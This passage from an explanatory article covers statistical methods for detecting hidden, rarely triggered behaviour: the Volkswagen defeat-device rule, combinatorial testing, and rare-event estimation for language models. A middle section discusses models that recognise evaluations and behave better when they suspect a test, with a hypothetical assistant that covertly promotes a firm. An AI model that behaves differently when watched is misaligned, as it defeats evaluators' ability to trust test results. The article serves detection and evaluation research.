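If no failure needs more than six conditions, tests that cover every combination of values for any six settings will find every failure that exhaustive testing would. A device with 20 settings and ten values for each has 10^20 possible inputs, but Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of four settings. With 100 yes-or-no features, the earlier coin-flip calculation gives about 1,900 tests for a 99 per cent chance of covering every combination of six. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, several studies found that covering combinations of four to six settings caught every fault that exhaustive testing caught. The method suits software whose settings have few values, or values that testers can sort into a few classes. It may work less well when a failure depends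 on the order of events.

### Accidental faults and deliberate triggers

These records are a much weaker guide to triggers that someone has chosen. Programmers don't try to hide their mistakes, whereas an attacker can choose the length of a conjunction and may be able to add features with little effort. In the hardware Trojan experiments, almost every test missed triggers of 24 input bits. The collision-avoidance column in the table may also be a hint of this difference. It is the only column based on errors that researchers planted, and it has the smallest share of failures with two or fewer conditions, but it covers only one program.

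The records also leave out failures that nobody has seen. Suppose a fault needs ten independent conditions, each of which holds in one run in ten. It occurs on average once in 10 billion runs, so it may never appear in a database of failures. The limit of six may therefore partly reflect which faults people can find.

Counting conditions also doesn't measure how rare they are. If a program misbehaves when its password field contains one secret phrase, a tester who treats the field as a single setting counts one condition. But a tester who tries one empty, one short and one long password would almost certainly miss the phrase. Even an accidental fault with a single condition can be disastrous. Kuhn and colleagues cite the loss of the first Ariane 5, whose software failed because the rocket's horizontal speed was higher than the earlier Ariane 4's.

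A single condition is enough to evade any number of tests if the tests never meet it. Some car manufacturers have exploited this deliberately.

### The rule in the diesel cars

Regulators usually measure a car's emissions on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a published speed profile, which in the main US city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. Because the conditions are public and always the same, a manufacturer can program a car to recognise them. A *defeat device* weakens the emission controls under conditions that drivers can expect in normal use.

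A trigger condition can be very simple. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes how General Motors altered the fuel mixture of some Cadillacs in the early 1990s whenever the air conditioning was on. Official tests took place with it off, so the trigger was a single feature. The paper also describes a special schedule, in the software of a diesel Fiat 500X, for cleaning the part that traps nitrogen oxides. The schedule applied only until the engine had run for 1,600 seconds or burned 1.3 litres of fuel, so the trigger for the dirtier behaviour was a disjunction of two features. Contag and colleagues regard this as a defeat device, though Fiat Chrysler had stated in 2016 that its diesel cars had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test.

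Volkswagen's rule was much more elaborate. Its engine software contained a variable with the innocent name "acoustic condition", which selected between test mode and road mode. Leaving out a few other conditions that could end test mode, the rule in a Passat from December 2014 was:

test mode = S AND (B₁ OR B₂ OR … OR B₁₀)

S requires that, when the engine starts, the coolant, fuel and oil are all between −50 and 140 °C and the air pressure is at least 795 hectopascals, which is normal at an altitude of about 2,000 metres. Nearly every start below that altitude meets S, both in the laboratory and on the road.

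Each B stands for a band of distances, most of which followed one or more official tests. If d(t) is the distance driven by time t, then Bᵢ holds as long as

Lᵢ(t) ≤ d(t) ≤ Uᵢ(t)

at every moment so far, where Lᵢ and Uᵢ are the lower and upper edges of the band. Once the car has left a band, that band stays broken for the rest of the drive. When all ten are broken, the car switches to road mode.

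The software had five bands in 2007 and seven in early 2009. Some followed one test closely, but one in the 2014 version was wide enough to match ten tests. A wide band would also match many ordinary drives, so the three newest bands had an extra check. Because a car on rollers doesn't need to turn corners, the check ruled out a match if the steering wheel stayed more than 20 degrees from the centre for a second. California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's cars by the time the company added this check.

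Reversing the rule gives the trigger condition for the hidden behaviour:

road mode = NOT S OR (NOT B₁ AND NOT B₂ AND … AND NOT B₁₀)

Ordinary driving soon satisfies the second part, even though it is a conjunction of ten features, because nearly every drive leaves every band. In an official test, at least one feature is always false. The firing rate is therefore close to 100 per cent in normal driving and zero in official tests.

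The set of drives that count as tests is non-convex, even though each band is convex. If two drives stay within the same band, a drive whose distance is always halfway between theirs does too, but this need not hold for drives in different bands. Suppose that after ten minutes the band for a slow city test runs from 3 to 4 kilometres and the band for a motorway test runs from 12 to 13. Drives of 3.5 and 12.5 kilometres can both count as tests, but the drive halfway between them covers 8 kilometres and is in neither band. The set of drives that trigger road mode isn't convex either. Drives of 2 and 5 kilometres are both outside the city band, but the drive halfway between them can be inside it.

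This shape makes the whole rule awkward to map, but a tester who only wants to set off the hidden behaviour can do so with almost any drive outside the official tests.

### How road measurements exposed the cars

According to Thiruvengadam (2019), the study that exposed the cars began when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars sold in the United States. The ICCT wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could meet the strict US limit on nitrogen oxides, and neither it nor the university was looking for a defeat device.

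For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable instruments in the cars and drove them on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both as Volkswagens. On the official city test in a California state laboratory, the two cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, well below the limit of about 0.043.

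The comparison ruled out some ordinary explanations. A cold engine usually emits more, but the official test includes a cold start and the road tests began with warm engines, so this should have made the road results look better. The third car, also a diesel, met the limit on every route except the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times the limit, so the other routes were not too demanding for a diesel car.

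A less varied road test could have missed the problem. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, one of the Volkswagens averaged six times the emissions limit, but it stayed below the limit on some flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour. Leaving the laboratory was enough to trigger road mode, but the tester also needed driving conditions that made its effects visible.

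Thompson and colleagues could find the excess emissions without knowing anything about bands or steering wheels. Their report came out in May 2014, but the explanation came only in September 2015, when Volkswagen's engineers admitted to California's regulator that they had used a defeat device. By then the company had sold many of the roughly 590,000 affected US cars counted in EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

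High emissions on the road don't alone prove that a car recognises its test. According to a University of Michigan article, the British, German and French governments later tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90 per cent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, by a factor of more than six on average. The manufacturers argued that their software was legal because the rules allow weaker controls in some circumstances, such as when the engine needs protection.

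### Recovering the rule from the software

Contag and colleagues had to read the software to find the actual rule. They used leaked technical documents to understand a few versions, then wrote a program, CurveDiff, to search many more. CurveDiff looks for places where the software looks up two curves with the same time value and then checks whether the distance driven lies between the results. It then compares each pair of curves with the known official tests.

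CurveDiff successfully analysed 924 of 963 software files, taking less than two minutes per file on average. It found a possible defeat device in 406 files, and in 333 of these at least one band was switched on. The search needed no test drives, but it required knowing the form of the rule. CurveDiff would miss Fiat's timer, which uses no distance curves, and any rule based on other measurements, such as torque.

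US law also requires manufacturers to give regulators a list of every device that changes a car's emission controls, along with a justification and the measurements to which it responds (ICCT, 2016). A tester with an honest list would know which features to vary. After the scandal, regulators also made their tests less predictable. EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices, and California's regulator, CARB, introduced enhanced tests for diesel cars.

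### Language models that recognise tests

A language model could have a similar condition without anyone planting it. It would need to tell tests from real use and change its behaviour accordingly. Researchers found evidence of both in 2025.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked models to tell the two kinds apart. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats.

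Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. They found evidence that models take fewer of these actions when their reasoning shows awareness of being tested, and that this awareness is part of the cause. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model said it suspected it was being tested in about 13 per cent of conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed internal activity related to this suspicion, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common.

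These effects are much less clear-cut than Volkswagen's switch. The models sometimes misbehaved even when they identified a possible test, and often behaved well when they didn't. Newer models may also differ from those of 2025. Still, the studies show that good laboratory results can depend partly on the laboratory setting.

A model can't directly observe whether it is being tested, so its trigger condition has to be a rule about clues in the input, such as an invented company, an unusually tidy dilemma or a request that resembles a known benchmark. If any one of twenty clues is enough to make the model behave well, the hidden behaviour appears only when all twenty are absent. That may be true of most real conversations, but a tester who removes nineteen of the clues would still see only good behaviour.

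Suppose the assistant pushes Northgate in 1 per cent of the conversations it classifies as real, and never in those it classifies as tests. A sample of 1,000 real conversations would contain about ten cases. If the assistant classifies only one laboratory test in 50 as real, the tester would need about 5,000 tests on average to see one case. If all the tests come from the same generator and share the same clue that they are tests, the tester would never see a case, however many tests were run.

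Detection also depends on what the software assumes when it is unsure whether it is being tested. Contag and colleagues point out that a defeat device can safely make mistakes in one direction, by treating real driving as a test, and Volkswagen's software assumed a test until the drive ruled one out. This did little to protect the company once someone drove the cars on a road, because ordinary driving was enough to rule out a test. A language model with the same default would be harder to catch in a laboratory, since testers would have to give it convincing evidence of real use. A model with the opposite default, which behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, would be exposed by any test that lacks them.

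A tester can sometimes supply the evidence in a sentence. For example, a statement in the system prompt that nobody reviews the answers triggered the five models that Kane and colleagues built. For a model that does not act on such statements alone, the tester would need a more realistic setting, for example one with working tools, a long history and users who make typing errors.

A tester can get a partial signal from any suspicions the model writes down. If the model writes that a company seems invented, the tester can replace the company and see whether the comment disappears. This works only while the model writes down what it detects, and training it not to mention tests could remove the signal without removing its ability to recognise them.

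The closest equivalent of the road measurements is to compare a model's answers in real conversations with its answers to similar requests in laboratory tests. As with the cars, a large difference would be a reason to investigate, even if nobody knew which clue had caused it. It could also have an innocent cause, such as real users asking vaguer questions. The measurement is harder than it was for the cars, because an instrument can detect nitrogen oxides, whereas someone has to decide in advance which answers count as harmful. Real users will also have received some harmful answers before the tester sees them, so a developer who relies on this method has reason to begin with a small release.

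## What a test that finds nothing shows

When a tester runs a system many times and never sees a hidden behaviour, the behaviour may be absent or rare. The number of tests limits how common it can be.

### The rule of three

If the firing rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests all miss is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that fits a clean result reasonably well is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

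(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5 per cent of such tests would find nothing, so 3/n is a 95 per cent upper bound on the firing rate.

After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.03 per cent, which still allows about 300,000 events in a billion uses. The invented assistant, which pushes Northgate once in 17,500 messages, would pass 10,000 tests on ordinary traffic 56 per cent of the time. It would then push Northgate about 57,000 times in a billion messages.

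Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result on a 520-prompt safety benchmark should change a tester's beliefs. Suppose the tester is unsure whether a model gives harmful answers to 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent of prompts. A clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by almost 14. If the two rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, it multiplies them by only 1.3, and for rates a hundred times lower the odds barely change.

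The rule also requires independent tests. If a tester writes ten scenarios and rewords each one 1,000 times, a trigger that depends on the scenario has had only ten chances to fire, and the bound is 26 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines results of zero published by AI developers and finds that the counts behind them often can't be used in such a formula. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, and an Anthropic result counted tasks with up to 30 attempts each. A "0%" reported without the number of tests may be a small nonzero rate that was rounded down.

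The tester must also recognise the behaviour. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a drug trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a judge notices only half of the assistant's recommendations of Northgate, the bound doubles to 6/n.

### When the inputs change

The bound holds only for the distribution of inputs the tester used. Suppose a nurses' union adopts the assistant after 10,000 tests on general traffic found nothing. All the assistant's users are now nurses, so the trigger fires on one message in 175, which is 19 times the bound.

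Long conjunctions are the most sensitive to changes in how common their features are. If each of k independent features becomes r times as common, a conjunction of them fires r^k times as often. When three rare features each become ten times as common, their conjunction fires 1,000 times as often, compared with about ten times for their disjunction. An upper bound of 0.03 per cent on how often the conjunction fires would then become 30 per cent.

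Testing on real traffic can reduce this problem. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying users' past conversations and having a new model write its own version of the last answer. This also makes tests harder for the model to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real ones and nearly all of the traditional evaluations.

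In the experiments reported in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI did not expect the replay method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A replay of a million messages would miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million about 90 per cent of the time. The replay can also differ from real use in ways other than the prompts. In one case, the model used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast that this would happen 1.7 times per 100,000 messages, but it happened 35.2 times per 100,000 after release. Most of the error came from differences between the replay's software environment and the real one.

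### What 10,000 clean tests exclude

The rule of three holds for a trigger of any shape, but the shape determines which triggers the rule excludes. The table shows the chance that 10,000 tests all miss a trigger, first for traffic where each feature occurs independently in one message in 1,000, then for tests that set each feature by a coin flip.

| Trigger condition | Chance of missing, ordinary traffic | Chance of missing, coin-flip tests |
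|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.005% | almost 0 |
| Disjunction or parity of three | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Conjunction of two | 99% | almost 0 |
| Conjunction of three | 99.999% | almost 0 |
| Conjunction of ten | almost 100% | 0.006% |
| Conjunction of twenty | almost 100% | 99% |

Finding nothing in ordinary traffic is therefore good evidence against triggers that are single features, disjunctions or parities at these frequencies, but almost no evidence against even a two-part conjunction. Finding nothing in coin-flip tests rules out much more. With a list of 100 features, 10,000 such tests have a more than 99 per cent chance of setting off every possible conjunction of up to eight features, and therefore any other rule on up to eight features that can fire at all. They do not rule out triggers that depend on a feature missing from the list.

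Suppose a hidden behaviour has the trigger condition (A AND B) OR C, and a developer removes C. If 10,000 tests on ordinary traffic then find nothing, that is good evidence that C no longer triggers the behaviour, but the tests had a 99 per cent chance of missing the remaining trigger, A AND B.

For numerical inputs, the rule of three holds whether the trigger region is compact or scattered, because it bounds the total share of inputs that activate the trigger.

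### The chance that the next test shows something new

A tester who can sort results into kinds can learn more than the rule of three provides. A fuzzer, for example, can record the path that each input takes through a program. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats these paths as an ecologist would treat species, and uses the *Good-Turing estimate* for the chance that the next input takes a path not seen before:

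U = f₁/n

Here n is the number of tests and f₁ is the number of paths that exactly one test has taken. If a given test had come last, its path would have been new only when no other test had taken it, which is true of exactly f₁ of the tests. If the tests are independent, their order doesn't matter, so f₁/n estimates how often a test at this stage takes a new path.

The same estimate can show how much of a disjunction remains unseen. Suppose ten alternatives each fire on one message in 10,000, and the tester can tell which one caused each hit. After 10,000 messages, the tester might have seen four alternatives once, two twice and four not at all. The estimate is then 4/10,000, which equals the combined firing rate of the four unseen alternatives. *STADS* also estimates the total number of kinds with Chao1, which adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already seen, where f₂ is the number seen exactly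 twice. Here it gives 6 + 16/4, or ten.

Both estimates work well in this example because the alternatives are equally common. If nine of them fire once in 10,000 messages and the tenth once in a million, then after 100,000 messages the tester will probably have seen each of the nine about ten times and will not have seen the tenth. No alternative has appeared exactly once, so both methods estimate that nothing remains. The tenth alternative would still fire about 1,000 times in a billion uses.

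If the tester sorts answers only into "normal" and "hidden behaviour" and has never seen hidden behaviour, the Good-Turing estimate of its rate is zero, whereas the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/n. The Good-Turing estimate is useful only if the tester uses finer categories and getting closer to the trigger produces an answer in a new category.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes using the estimate to measure *residual risk*, the chance that an attacker finds a flaw that the tester missed. This assumes that the attacker has a similar or less efficient fuzzer and similar or smaller resources, but someone who planted the trigger doesn't need a fuzzer to find it.

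The estimate also assumes that each path's probability stays about the same throughout testing. A fuzzer that uses coverage feedback breaks this assumption, because it concentrates on inputs similar to those that reached new code. Take the program that checks for the word MAZE one letter at a time. Random inputs begin with MA once in 65,536 tests, but after the fuzzer keeps an input that begins with M, changing the second letter at random gives MA once in 256 tries. Counts from before the fuzzer found the M would therefore underestimate its chance of finding MA. *STADS* treats the size of this bias, and how to correct it, as questions for experiment.

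### Estimating a rate that random tests can't reach

A tester can estimate a very low firing rate by making the trigger more common in the tests and correcting for this. In *importance sampling*, each hit on an input x counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, where p(x) is the input's probability in ordinary use and q(x) is its probability in the tests.

Suppose a nurse, a mortgage and a weekend each appear independently in half of the tests for the invented assistant. One test in eight sets off the behaviour, and each hit counts as (1/17,500)/(1/8), so the average over all tests estimates the true rate of 1/17,500. With 400 tests, the typical error is about 13 per cent. Matching that accuracy with ordinary traffic would take about a million messages, but this tester already knew which features to make more common.

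Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested whether an automated search can find a suitable distribution. They estimated how often small language models with one, two and four layers would choose a particular next token after random text of a given type. The tokens had true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they established with 4.3 billion runs for each model and type of text. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs.

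One method raised the probability of each input token separately, according to its average effect on the output. Wu and Hilton point out that it may fail if an output becomes likely only when the last two tokens match, because neither token has an effect by itself. Parities cause the same difficulty. A second method changed one token at a time in a complete input, so it could account for such interactions. The second method did better on the larger models, and the simpler first method did better on the smaller ones.

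Another method estimates the probability without finding any input that produces the output. It splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It was less accurate than importance sampling but better than random testing. In principle, such methods can work even when searching for an input is infeasible. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input with a given SHA-256 hash, but treating the hash as random gives the right probability of one in 2^256.

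Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, continued this work on similar small models. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. Recombining activations tended to give estimates that were too high, because uncorrelated parts are not always independent. Their method divides the problem into levels. If one activation in ten passes the first level, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on through six levels, the final probability is one in a million, but each level only requires estimating a probability of one in ten. This method was more accurate than recombination in the one-layer and four-layer models when errors in both directions counted equally. Recombination could do better when underestimates counted for more, so a tester who mainly fears missing a trigger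 might prefer it.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used levels without access to a model's internals. They measured how often models give extremely long or repetitive answers. At each level, they kept the prompts that produced the worst answers and generated variations of them. As few as 200 runs were enough for an estimate. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

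This method suits behaviours that come in degrees. An answer can be somewhat too long, and a prompt that produces such an answer is a useful starting point for the next level. But if the assistant gives a nurse who asks about a mortgage on a Tuesday the same advice as anyone else, that near miss looks like every other prompt, and there is no intermediate level to use.

### Forecasting from the prompts that came closest

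A language model's answers usually vary at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer in a test might get a harmful one on another try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt gets a harmful answer on any one try its *elicitation probability*, p. They use the highest values of p in a small test to forecast the highest values in a much larger deployment.

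They first convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in random samples, suggests that for high scores this share often follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the highest score among n prompts, it extends the line to the point where S is 1/n.

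For example, suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10^−6 and the highest is 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, as the prompts have become ten times rarer. If this trend continues, the highest probability would be about one in 460 among 10,000 prompts and about one in 60 among 100,000. A test can therefore provide evidence of risk even when no harmful answer appears.

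To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured how likely four Claude models were to respond with a particular harmful sentence. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. About 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method.

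For a deployment of 10,000 prompts, increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the forecast's average error from 2.2 orders of magnitude to 1.3. Another experiment varied the system prompt and measured how often a model chose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions. When no test prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the forecast of the highest probability was wrong by 0.14 on average.

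Elicitation probabilities take little computation to measure for a fixed sentence, because the model outputs the probability of each word. For harmful answers in any wording, Jones and colleagues had to sample 100 to 500 answers per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of answers needed by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model and reweighting the results. This accounts only for random variation among the answers to a given prompt, so someone still has to supply a prompt that meets the trigger condition or comes close.

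### Sharp conjunctions and missing branches

The forecasts depend on near misses having higher scores than ordinary prompts. Suppose a trigger needs three independent features, each present in one prompt in 20. It fires on one prompt in 8,000, so a test of 1,000 prompts has an 88 per cent chance of missing it. But the test will typically include about seven prompts with two of the features. If having two features makes the behaviour more likely, these prompts may have most of the ten highest scores, and the forecast will rise.

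If the model responds only when all three features are present, the seven near misses score no higher than other prompts. The forecast will then be the same as for a model with no hidden behaviour, although a million uses would set off the trigger about 125 times. Kaneko's search for up to ten strings suggests that partial sets often have some effect, but one TrojAI team showed that an attacker can weaken this effect. Jones and colleagues tested behaviours that ordinary models show to varying degrees, not planted triggers, so their error figures don't apply to a trigger that requires every feature.

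*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies three sources of error in the forecast. The first is random noise in the highest test scores. The second is that the true scores follow a curve instead of a straight line. The third is a rare kind of input that is absent from the test but present in deployment, which makes the forecast too low. Such an input could belong to a branch of a disjunction that the tester has not seen.

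In one constructed example, a model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 per cent of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts had about an 87 per cent chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. The problem also appeared with real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply to a toxic prompt with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

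Their remedy is to train the model so that its highest scores follow the line more closely. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. The training needs examples of the rare inputs, so it does little against a branch nobody has suspected.

Importance sampling has the same weakness. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a few early runs to find where a model's failures cluster, concentrates its tests there, and estimates error rates of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent with a standard error of about 1 per cent of the estimate. But if the early runs miss a cluster, later tests may rarely reach it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to a model's possible answers, calls this problem *under-coverage* and warns that it can make the estimate extremely unstable or cause it to collapse.

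Suppose the assistant promotes Northgate when nurses ask about mortgages at weekends, and also in reply to any message in Welsh, which accounts for one message in 1,000. A tester who knows only about the nurses has a language model write 10,000 test messages, and the model writes in Welsh once in a million messages. There is a 99 per cent chance that the tests include no Welsh message. In that case, the tester's estimate of how often the assistant promotes Northgate will be close to one in 17,500, with a small margin of error, although the true rate is more than 18 times higher. If one Welsh message does appear, it counts as 1,000 hits, because Welsh is 1,000 times rarer in the tests than in ordinary use. The estimate then rises to about 10 per cent, which is roughly 95 times too high. A random sample of 10,000 ordinary messages would almost certainly have revealed the Welsh trigger, so a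 tester using a targeted method has good reason to run one as well.
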